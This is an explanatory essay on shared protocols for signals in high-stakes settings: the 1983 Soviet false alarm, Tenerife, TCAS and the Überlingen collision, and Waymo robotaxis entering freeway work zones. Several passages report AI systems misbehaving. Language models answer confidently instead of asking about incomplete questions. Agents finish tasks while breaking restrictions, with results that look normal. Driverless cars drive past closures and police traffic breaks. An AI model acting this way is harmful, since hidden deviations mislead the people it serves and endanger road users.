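# Common languages and standard protocols for communication between AI systems and between humans and machines in high-stakes settings

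## What it takes for two readers to understand a signal the same way

A signal is anything one party does or sends from which another party draws a conclusion. Radio messages, alarms, a police officer's raised hand and a warship's change of course are all signals. When the stakes are high, people have long tried to agree in advance on what a signal means. Pilots, soldiers and programmers all use protocols, which are agreed rules for what messages the parties may send, in what form and order, and what must follow each one. AI systems now send and receive signals too, when they warn operators, take instructions in ordinary language and pass work to one another. If the sender and receiver understand a message differently, the result can be a collision, a wrong order or an escalating crisis. A well-documented case of such a misunderstanding comes from the Cold War.

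### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite detected bright light over the missile fields of Montana. A computer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow classified the light as a missile launch, and within minutes as several. Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled a siren, a red screen reading "launch", and a reliability rating of "highest". After the computer reported a fifth missile, the alert changed to "missile strike". The light probably came from the sun. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) found that the satellite, the missile field and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight that looked like a rocket's exhaust.

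Petrov read the same alert as a fault. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful account of why. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely, that a real one would involve more than a handful of missiles, and that such a new system might well be wrong. He told the BBC that radar operators had registered no missiles either, although the protocol required the decision to rest on the computer readouts. He reported a malfunction, and later said the odds that he was right were about even. Very little of his reasoning drew on the alert itself, which the computer had issued after matching a patch of light to a pattern. He weighed it against what he knew about how wars begin and how often the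 system failed.

There is little evidence for the popular claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. The alarm apparently went up the chain automatically as far as the General Staff, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) counts at least three layers of assessment above Petrov's post. Soviet procedure also required nuclear detonations on Soviet soil before any launch order. On the alarm alone, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but does not order a launch. Podvig therefore considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov's own explanations also varied. He told TIME in 2015 that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war, but in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) he said he had had no time to think about that. It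 would be hard to write this kind of judgement into a procedure for other officers to follow.

### Where understanding can fail

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, defines a misunderstanding as a gap between what a speaker meant to get across and what the listener took the message to mean. If *M* is the intended meaning and *M′* the reconstructed one, a misunderstanding exists when

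*d*(*M*, *M′*) ≥ *τ*

where *d* measures how far apart the two meanings are and *τ* is the point at which the difference matters, because the listener would act, commit or conclude differently. Abbaschian gives neither *d* nor *τ* a numerical form, so the formula cannot yet measure anything. It does make two things clear. Harmless differences do not count, and a misunderstanding exists whether or not anybody notices it.

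A perfectly transmitted signal can still be misunderstood. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the transmitted message *X* after receiving the signal *Y*. When it is zero, every symbol has come through. But the theory assumes that the rules for encoding and decoding are known and fixed, and two people, or a person and a machine, may apply different rules.

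The simplest failure is that a message does not arrive. In January 1995 Norway gave notice of a research rocket launch. A Russian early-warning radar detected the launch and, by all indications, set off an alarm. Podvig thinks the radar's operators most likely never received the notice.

A message may also break the rules of syntax, which set its permitted form. For example, a program that accepts altitudes only in figures cannot use "about ten thousand feet". Software can catch these errors comparatively easily because checking form requires no knowledge of the subject.

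Semantics, which is what a message means under the agreed rules, is harder because ordinary words depend on knowledge that no rule lists. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a 2019 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to "put a glass of water down". A person would look for a table, but a robot could set the glass on the floor, or drop it, and still have done what the words said. Designers of languages for software have tried to solve this problem by formally defining what each message means.

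A receiver can understand every word of a message and still mistake its purpose. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a senior party official how it worked, without notifying his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the resulting alarm reached the General Staff. The army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. The United States had a similar false alarm on 9 November 1979. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, an exercise tape on a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, produced a false warning and set off alert measures.

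Finally, the receiver may doubt that a message is true, or that its sender had the authority to send it. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One centre obeyed, and the others recognised the order as an error. The 1983 alarm is a similar case. The alert reached Petrov in the right form, and he knew what "launch" meant and what his instructions required, but he did not believe the alert.

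These levels build on one another. Abbaschian uses a ladder that the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1996, in which success at one level is evidence of success at every level below it. A sensible answer to a question shows that the question arrived. Success at one level is not evidence of success at the levels above it, so any single check is limited. A readback, in which the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can catch a misunderstanding before anyone acts, is a good test of whether the right words came through. But an officer can repeat a training alarm word for word and still think it means war. A readback also does not help a crew choose between two clear but contradictory instructions, as one crew had to before the collision over Überlingen in 2002.

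### Repair, and why a machine may not start it

People often misunderstand each other, but they usually recover by correcting themselves and each other as they talk, which linguists call repair. A survey of twelve languages, which Abbaschian cites, found that someone starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, with a "who?", a "sorry?" or a correction. Each reply also shows how the speaker understood the last remark, so an odd reply may mean there was a misunderstanding. Through these exchanges, speakers build common ground, which is what both know and know that the other knows. Even between people, some misunderstandings go unnoticed because silence is easily mistaken for agreement. The process is less reliable when one party is a machine, because people start fewer repairs when they know that the words they are answering come from an artificial agent.

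A machine may fail to detect that a message needs repair. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) observes that language models, which are AI systems trained on text to read and write ordinary language, often settle on one interpretation of an incomplete question and answer it confidently. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with speech in *Pardon?*. They took 1,000 spoken questions from each of two collections and replaced the words needed to answer them with silence or noise, so that no human listener could have answered. A response earned full marks for asking about the missing part, half marks for a general refusal and none for an answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5% of the intact questions in one collection correctly and scored 63 out of 100 on the damaged ones. In the other collection, which had longer recordings, it scored 11 on the damaged questions.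 Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, answered 77% of the intact questions in the first collection correctly and scored 1 on the damaged ones.

Those models are no longer current, but newer ones have a related difficulty when they work as AI agents, carrying out tasks through actions such as calling software tools. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 48 computer tasks to five recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, and made parts of the instructions vague or left them out. When the goal was unclear, many runs stalled, some of them with a request for information. When the restrictions were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that kept to the restrictions fell by 73 points. The scoring included restrictions that nobody had told the agent about, so this drop is less a sign of disobedience than of how normal the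 outcome can look when the agent has finished the task and nothing in the result shows that the person wanted something different. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman used the term "garden path" for such a situation, in which the error stays hidden until its source is difficult to reconstruct.

Asking a machine whether it is sure is a poor way to check its answer. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models mathematical problems, about half of which were unanswerable, and then challenged the replies. GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong answers, while a DeepSeek model kept only 57% of its correct answers when asked just "Are you sure?" A user who does not already know the solution cannot tell from either reaction whether the first answer was correct.

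Developers can change this behavior by training a model to ask about incomplete instructions. A model trained with one such method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked a question in response to 85.6% of incomplete instructions and correctly determined whether a question was necessary in about 84% of all cases. This is a large improvement, though the model still failed to ask about roughly one in seven incomplete instructions.

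### Who is addressing whom

Abbaschian gives an example in which a message passes from one person to another through two AI assistants. A head of state tells an assistant to write to the defence ministry, but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out, because the answer seems obvious to the speaker. The assistant chooses the more drastic reading. The ministry's assistant then takes the letter for an order, though it was closer to a query. The minister reads a summary with no hedging and infers that the matter is urgent. Each mistake is ordinary, and nobody has a reason to ask for clarification at any step.

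The three links fail in somewhat different ways. When a message from a human to a machine fails, it is usually because the person left out something any colleague would know.

When machines communicate only with each other, there may be no one with a reason to stop and question a message. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, gave pairs of GPT-4o agents puzzles in which each agent could see or do only part of what was needed. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles, ranging from 80% when they compared two versions of a scene to 34% when one had to describe abstract shapes to the other. Unsuccessful pairs tended to ignore feedback and repeat what had already failed. Extra instructions aimed at these faults raised the average to 70.5%. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes one group of such failures as "silences", in which every message is well-formed but an agent doesn't ask a question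 it needs to ask. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes much of the problem to agents handing over work in free text instead of a fixed structure. That is a fair argument for standard message formats, but a format guarantees only syntax, and two agents can fill in the same field correctly and still mean different things by it.

A person who receives a signal from a machine can at least draw on experience to interpret it, as Petrov did, but the machine may give little help. In the sessions reported in *DigitalCoach* (2026), AI coaches teaching people to use software lost track of what was on the learner's screen and did not point out mistakes unless the learner asked. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that when a person and an AI system could not see the same view, both put less effort into clarifying and correcting, partly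 because the AI often failed to clarify even when asked.

The parties discussed so far all wanted to be understood, but rivals may not. A standard language helps less between them, since a lie can follow the rules of syntax and semantics as well as the truth can. Abbaschian excludes deception from the definition of misunderstanding because a successful deceiver has conveyed exactly the intended meaning. Honest rivals can also struggle to be believed. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. According to Podvig, it had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces, yet the pledge met with considerable scepticism, and the United States took the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s for an attempt to gain that capability. A false pledge is easy to make. A costly signal is more believable because a dishonest sender would lose a lot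 by sending it, as a state planning a first strike would if it scrapped the missiles it needed.

Actions are open to the same doubt. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that governments could plausibly read China's May 2024 military exercises around Taiwan as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. It adds that a precaution taken in response, such as extra surveillance, may look to the other side like a search for targets. Rivals still share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, so they may agree to make some signals unmistakable while keeping others vague. Researchers have begun to use simulated nuclear crises to test whether AI models in the role of national leaders can be trusted to send honest signals.

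Four questions help to compare these cases: what the parties had standardised, who read the signal differently, what caught the error or could have caught it, and who could enforce the rule. In 1983 the Soviet military had standardised the wording of the alert, its reliability rating and the chain of reporting. The computer and the duty officer, Petrov, read the light over Montana differently. The visual picture and the radars, which did not depend on the algorithm's output, gave Petrov grounds for doubt. A single hierarchy could enforce the rules. A commission reporting to the minister of defence traced the fault to the software, and Petrov was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. Two companies whose agents exchange messages, or two rival navies, have no such common superior.

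## Aircraft collision warnings and the Überlingen accident

Airline crews and air traffic controllers from different countries have no common commander, but they share rules for what to say on the radio and what must be done in response. Many of these rules came out of accidents. The 1977 collision at Tenerife exposed a weakness in the spoken phrases. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002, the rules had not settled what a crew should do if a controller's order conflicted with an instruction from the collision warning system.

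### Tenerife and the word "take-off"

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s, from KLM and Pan American, were at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife. They had diverted there after a bombing at their destination on Gran Canaria, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*. The KLM aircraft began its take-off in poor visibility while the Pan American aircraft was still taxiing along the same runway, and the collision killed 583 people.

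The tower had just given the KLM crew a route clearance, which sets out the path to fly after departure but does not permit take-off. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation concluded in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) that the captain decided to take off as soon as he heard this clearance. The aviation safety library SKYbrary reconstructs the exchange in *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977*. The first officer, who had recognised that the take-off was beginning, ended his readback with "we are now at take-off", which can mean that an aircraft is waiting in position or that it is already taking off. The tower answered "OK, stand by for take-off... I will call you", which makes sense only as a reply to a waiting aircraft. The Pan American crew immediately radioed that they were still on the runway, but their transmission overlapped with the tower's, and interference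 partly masked both in the KLM cockpit.

The Spanish investigators concluded that the fundamental cause was that the captain took off without clearance, did not obey "stand by" and did not stop when Pan American reported its position. Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, quotes another finding, that both sides had used their usual terminology and that it "gave rise to misinterpretation". The two findings are compatible, because the captain acted on a permission he did not have and the vocabulary made it hard for anyone else to notice in time. The safety recommendations, as summarised in the *Final Report Collision between B747 KLM and B747 PAN AM Los Rodeos* (1978) from Spain's Ministerio de Fomento, called for standard phraseology in all normal radio traffic and for keeping the phrase "take-off" out of departure clearances.

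Under the international phraseology that followed, controllers and pilots say "take-off" only when giving or cancelling permission to take off, and otherwise say "departure". Pilots must also read back clearances that concern a runway, and the controller must listen for mistakes. The restriction on "take-off" matters more than the readback rule for an accident like Tenerife, because the KLM first officer did read his clearance back. His readback could confirm the route, but not what the captain thought the clearance allowed. Listeners have less to infer when a word stands for a single act, and military brevity codes rely on the same principle.

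### How two aircraft agree on a manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last resort when a controller overlooks a conflict between aircraft, a case in which better phrases do not help. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, calls such equipment ACAS. A 2011 booklet by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, traces the idea to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. TCAS II, the version that gives pilots instructions, entered regular service in 1990.

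TCAS works with the transponder, a radio on each aircraft that replies automatically when another station interrogates it. The unit interrogates the aircraft around it and calculates their distance, altitude and direction from the replies. It repeats the process every second, out to about 14 nautical miles, according to FAA slides for a 2024 ICAO meeting. It then estimates how much time is left:

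*τ* = *r* / *v*

where *r* is the distance between the two aircraft, *v* is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and *τ* (tau) is roughly the time until they are closest. Time is a better trigger than distance. Two aircraft five miles apart may be perfectly safe on parallel courses, but if they are closing at 900 knots they have 20 seconds.

Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when tau falls to 48 seconds and the vertical gap is too small. The crew hears "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft, but must not manoeuvre on this advisory alone. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The computer chooses the instruction by projecting the other aircraft's path and modelling both a climb and a descent by its own aircraft. It assumes that the pilot starts to react within five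 seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. It selects the direction that gives enough vertical separation and, if possible, avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude.

If the two aircraft's computers chose directions independently, they might send both aircraft the same way. The first computer to choose therefore transmits a message that restricts the other to the opposite direction, and repeats it every second. Occasionally both computers choose the same direction at the same moment. Each aircraft's transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and the computer with the higher address then reverses its choice. An instrument in each cockpit shows the vertical speed to aim for, and a synthetic voice says "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", which the other crew does not hear.

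### The last minute over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were both at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on courses that crossed at a right angle. The Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. The following sequence comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, who combined data from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

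| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | Instructor orders a descent before the controller has finished speaking | | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet and to expedite |
| 21:34:56 | "Climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down | "Descend, descend"; the captain complies | |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot: "It says 'climb'". Instructor: "He is guiding us down" | | |
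| 21:35:03 | Instructor acknowledges the repeated order | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | | "Increase descent" | |
| 21:35:13 | Instructor looks to the right | | Reports traffic at two o'clock; it is at ten o'clock |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | "Increase climb"; copilot repeats that it says "climb" | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

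All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, although the alerts came on time. When the first alert sounded, the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots, which gives a tau (distance divided by closing speed) of 50 seconds. At the resolution advisory, they were 7.11 nautical miles apart and tau was 36 seconds. They collided 50 seconds after the first alert and 36 seconds after the advisory.

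The controller was working alone at two adjacent workstations, handling two radio frequencies, while a colleague rested. Management had tolerated this arrangement for years. Maintenance had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen and shut down the main telephone system. He spent much of the last five minutes before the collision handling a delayed Airbus, and tried seven times to call its destination airport on a faulty backup line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict more than two minutes before the collision but could not get through to him. He ordered the descent a minute too late to preserve the required separation.

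The controller could not see that TCAS had contradicted his instruction, because its advisories did not appear on his display. His radar picture refreshed only every twelve seconds, so the Boeing's descent did not become visible to him until 21:35:24. He relied on the crew to report an advisory by radio. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, and the frequency was busy with the conversation between Zurich and the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew reported the advisory 23 seconds after it was issued. The first words were garbled because both pilots spoke at once, and the rest coincided with a call from the Airbus on the other frequency.

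Everyone in the Tupolev's cockpit could hear the contradiction. The instructor, who was in command, had already accepted the controller's order to descend when TCAS issued a command to climb seconds later. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. It suggests that the instructor trusted air traffic control, doubted that TCAS could override it, or did not know that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite command. Knowing this would have been decisive, because a TCAS command to climb is also evidence that the other aircraft is about to descend. The Tupolev's own computer was storing the Boeing's "descend" advisory at the time, but the crew heard only their own. There were other clues, since the navigator remarked that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them, and the copilot twice repeated the TCAS command. But the copilot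 had no official role on the flight, and nobody took up his objection.

### Manuals that could be read both ways

The instructor's choice was contrary to one sentence in the Tupolev's operations manual, which prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, but other passages supported the choice. The manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as "an additional instrument". Its table of responses listed "climb, climb" under the heading "recommendation to the crew".

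The TCAS manufacturer's guide had a similar problem. It called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean that TCAS takes over when the controller has failed, or that it is used only when no controller is available. It also said that pilots must follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a clearance. At ICAO, a clear warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory appeared in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications, while the operating procedures for pilots left them their "best judgement and full authority". No ICAO text dealt with a controller and TCAS giving opposite instructions at the same time. A leaflet from the European aviation authorities told pilots to follow TCAS in that situation, but it had no legal force for either aircraft.

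Under Russian right-of-way rules, a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same level was to descend, as the Tupolev did. Those rules did not apply over Germany, and the BFU found that right-of-way rules had no practical significance in the accident. TCAS was not compulsory on flights within Russia, and none of the Tupolev's pilots had practised responding to an advisory in a simulator. The BFU listed the inconsistent regulations among the systemic causes, along with the staffing in Zurich.

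On 31 January 2001, seventeen months before the Überlingen accident, a trainee controller in Japan who was handling two Japan Airlines aircraft on converging courses told the wrong one to descend. TCAS told that crew to climb and the other crew to descend. The first crew followed the controller and the second followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The pilots avoided each other by sight at the last moment, and about 100 people were injured. The controller in Japan addressed the wrong flight, whereas the Zurich controller spoke to the crew he meant to address, but in both cases one crew obeyed a person and the other obeyed a machine. When the Überlingen accident happened, the international texts still did not say plainly whether the controller's instruction or TCAS took priority.

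### Did the machines get it right?

The evidence supports much, but not all, of the view that the machines coordinated correctly and people caused the accident. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol simulated the encounter three times, using different sources of data. It found that both units had worked as designed and that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. Coordination was simple because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so it could descend and the Tupolev could climb without their paths crossing.

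But the two units had coordinated only their first advisories. When the Tupolev descended, both units had altitude data showing that the plan was failing, yet neither changed it. TCAS could already reverse an advisory in 2002, but only if the aircraft had moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This condition was meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less. The two aircraft were descending together and never met it. The units instead strengthened their original advisories, and they did not coordinate this step. The Boeing's "increase descent" came 14 seconds before the Tupolev's "increase climb". According to the BFU, the altitude difference shrank because the Boeing crew followed the stronger instruction.

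Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the accident. Eurocontrol tested it on the Überlingen data and found that it would have reversed the advisories and kept the aircraft far enough apart, provided the Boeing crew had responded. The machines exchanged their messages correctly, but their designers had assumed that each pilot would follow the resulting advisories. The controller's instruction reached the pilot through a separate channel with its own authority, and neither channel carried the other's instructions.

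### The repairs

In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller said before, during or after it. This is now the rule. The FAA tells pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicts with a clearance, and *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, notes that ICAO now agrees. ICAO's standards take effect through national law and airlines' manuals. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not contradict it and is not responsible for that aircraft's separation until the manoeuvre is over. Warnings of terrain or dangerous wind shear take precedence over TCAS and silence its voice alerts. Pilots may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft.

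The command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that pilots should reduce their rate of climb or descent, but the wording did not specify a reduction, and some pilots increased their rate. Version 7.1 of TCAS, whose specification appeared in June 2008, made a second repair by replacing this command with "level off, level off". The new command sometimes requires a larger reduction than necessary. The FAA expected controllers to see more aircraft level off unexpectedly, but accepted this because the new phrase had only one meaning.

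Version 7.1 also detects the kind of vertical chase that occurred over Überlingen and can reverse the advisories when one aircraft moves against its instruction. SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* cites an EU regulation on collision avoidance from December 2011, nine years after the accident. It takes far longer to agree on a fix for a shared standard and install it across the world's fleets than to find the fix.

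Progress on informing controllers has been slower. In 2004 the BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to transmit advisories to the ground automatically. Newer TCAS units broadcast an advisory when it first appears, whenever it changes, and every eight seconds in between. Yet the FAA wrote in 2011 that most controllers still could not know about an advisory unless a pilot reported it. The FAA was collecting the broadcasts at a planned twenty sites, but to study how TCAS performed rather than to show them to controllers on duty.

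When the autopilot flies an advisory, the response does not depend on the pilot's reaction. In its 2011 guidance, the FAA told pilots to disconnect the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand, but Airbus had by then introduced an autopilot mode on the A380 that flies it directly. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, looks up the best advisory in a table calculated in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, whereas TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Standards bodies published the specification for airliners in 2018. ACAS X keeps the familiar types of command and coordinates with older TCAS units, so airlines can introduce it gradually.

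### Whether pilots comply

None of these changes ensures that pilots follow an advisory. The FAA's evidence on compliance comes from voluntary reports by pilots and controllers since 1990, checked against radar data, and from studies of radar and flight recorders. Earlier analyses found that some pilots did not respond, responded late or went the wrong way. The FAA's clearest finding was that pilots did not follow a majority of first advisories that reversed an aircraft's existing direction, such as "climb" to a crew already descending. In response, the designers of version 7.0, approved in 1997, made such commands rarer. By 2011 the FAA considered wrong-way responses rare, and attributed most failures to respond to pilots who could see the other aircraft or were on parallel approaches. Voluntary reports probably miss many cases, so the continuous monitoring that the FAA set up in 2008 is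 a better basis for estimating how often pilots fail to comply.

Even after Überlingen, not every crew followed TCAS over the controller. Swiss investigators reported in 2013 on an incident in which one crew followed TCAS at first, then went back to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

Despite this, TCAS has been a success. The safety studies behind it estimated that it would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, even counting the few it causes. By 2011, about 25,000 units were in use on aircraft from many countries and manufacturers.

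### Why this standard was achievable

Everyone in the exchange wants to avoid a collision. A crew gains nothing by sending a false altitude, so each unit can rely on the other's messages, and the tie-break by address works because neither crew has a reason to contest the result. The system also needs few messages. In the basic exchange, one unit sends the other little more than the direction it must not take, and the cockpit voice uses about a dozen short phrases. Those phrases have physical meanings that anyone can check. For example, "climb" means a vertical speed of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and a recorder shows afterwards whether the aircraft reached it.

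Governments could also compel airlines to take part. The US Congress required TCAS after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and ICAO extended the requirement to large airliners worldwide from 2003. Even with these advantages, TCAS entered regular service 34 years after the Grand Canyon collision, and it took two more accidents or near-accidents to establish which order a pilot should follow when TCAS and the controller disagree. TCAS also depends on the other aircraft's transponder. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is switched off, and it cannot give a climb or descend command to avoid one that does not report its altitude.

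## Driverless cars and the signals of police and road crews

TCAS works because aircraft carry transponders that reply to it in a fixed format. Cones, flares and police officers have no transponders, so a driverless car must interpret them from its sensor data. In 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly misinterpreted these signals on American freeways.

### The freeway incidents of 2026

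Waymo's robotaxis began driving into closed freeway work zones in the spring. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such cases in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told the federal road safety regulator that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". SFist (2026) quoted posts by a frightened Bay Area passenger, who described a car that accelerated through cones and swerved around construction trucks while police chased it. This is one person's account, but it fits the pattern in the federal records.

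Waymo stopped its freeway service on 19 May and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. The recall was for a software update, and the cars were to stay off freeways until they received it, according to Curry (2026) in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them, often by weaving across the lanes. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

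California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman cites "recurring incursions" into work zones that continued despite corrections made after May. KQED reports that the order also covers testing. But the DMV's own statement refers to "driverless freeway operations", and Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

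Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continue. The California ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV has given no timeline.

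Waymo points out that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But traffic breaks and freeway closures make up a tiny share of the miles used to calculate that figure, so a car can have a very low average crash rate and still handle them badly.

### How a car interprets cones, flares and gestures

A driverless car senses the road with cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software detects objects, classifies them as, for example, cones, pedestrians or police cars, and tracks their movement. It compares the scene with a stored map, predicts what other road users will do and plans a path. Newer designs merge several of these steps into one trained model, which must still produce the same results.

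Gestures are harder to interpret because their meaning lies in movement. A common method estimates where a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists are and classifies how they move over time. Wiederer and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a training dataset of 250 sequences, each 16 to 90 seconds long, in which actors directed traffic. Their software had to label the gesture at every moment of a sequence. Even after correctly labeling a gesture as "stop", the car must determine whether the officer is addressing it or the car in the next lane. It must also judge whether the person has the authority to direct traffic, since an officer, unlike a bystander, can overrule a green light.

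Other signals depend on context in the same way. Cones may close a lane, a ramp or the whole road, or they may be sitting on the shoulder until a crew needs them. Crews also leave gaps in a line of cones for their own trucks, and a car that checks only whether it fits could wrongly drive through one. A flare may mark the edge of a blocked lane or warn of a crash around the bend. When a patrol car has its lights flashing, drivers should pass with care if it is on the shoulder but stay behind it if it is weaving across the lanes.

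A human driver who has never seen a traffic break can guess its purpose, because drivers know that police sometimes need an empty road. It is unclear whether the Waymo car on Interstate 280 failed to recognise the patrol vehicles or recognised them but treated them as slow traffic. Better detection could fix the first fault but not the second, in which the car would have perceived the signal correctly without understanding its purpose.

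Speed leaves little time to resolve doubts. The distance a car needs to stop is roughly

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time it takes to recognise the signal and *a* its rate of braking. At 65 miles per hour, or 29 metres per second, a car that needs one second to recognise a closure and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, travels about 170 metres before it stops. It therefore has to understand a row of knee-high cones from well over a football pitch away.

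A driver who does not understand an officer's signals can slow down, make eye contact or lower the window. Waymo's cars have a partial substitute. They can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the camera images and advises the car. But the software sends a question only when it detects uncertainty, so a car that mistakes a closed ramp for an open one will not send one, just as the language models confidently answered incomplete questions.

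### Teaching the car or changing the signal

One remedy is to train cars to read human signals better. Waymo worked hard on this before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes tests on public, closed and simulated roads, in which engineers varied the conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles to produce more examples. The company also worked with the California Highway Patrol on protocols for freeway driving. A year later, one of its cars tried to pass that agency's patrol vehicles.

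Companies must still train cars to read hand signals, because an officer who arrives first at a crash has to direct traffic with a flashlight and gestures before anyone can update a database. A company cannot list every arrangement of cones and patrol cars in advance, so it often learns of a gap in that training from an incident. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies applying for a permit to disclose common conditions that their cars cannot handle reliably, and gives construction zones as an example. This safeguard is limited because a company can disclose only the weaknesses it has found.

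The other remedy is to give the machine a signal in a form it can read directly. For roadworks, the main American format is the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), which the US Department of Transportation developed with state agencies and industry. A road authority publishes a continually updated file, called a feed, with an entry for each work zone. The entry gives the location as map coordinates, the start and end times, and the status of each lane, such as open or closed. Mapping services and car companies can read the same file. The format also covers roadside equipment, so an arrow board can transmit its location and the arrow it is showing, which gives cars the same instruction that human drivers see on the board.

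The meaning of the data was harder to agree on than its form. "Workers present", for example, could mean people working in the lane, people behind a barrier or a parked machine with nobody near it. WZDx therefore lets the publisher state which definition it is using. It also distinguishes verified times and positions from planned ones, because crews start late, finish early and move their cones.

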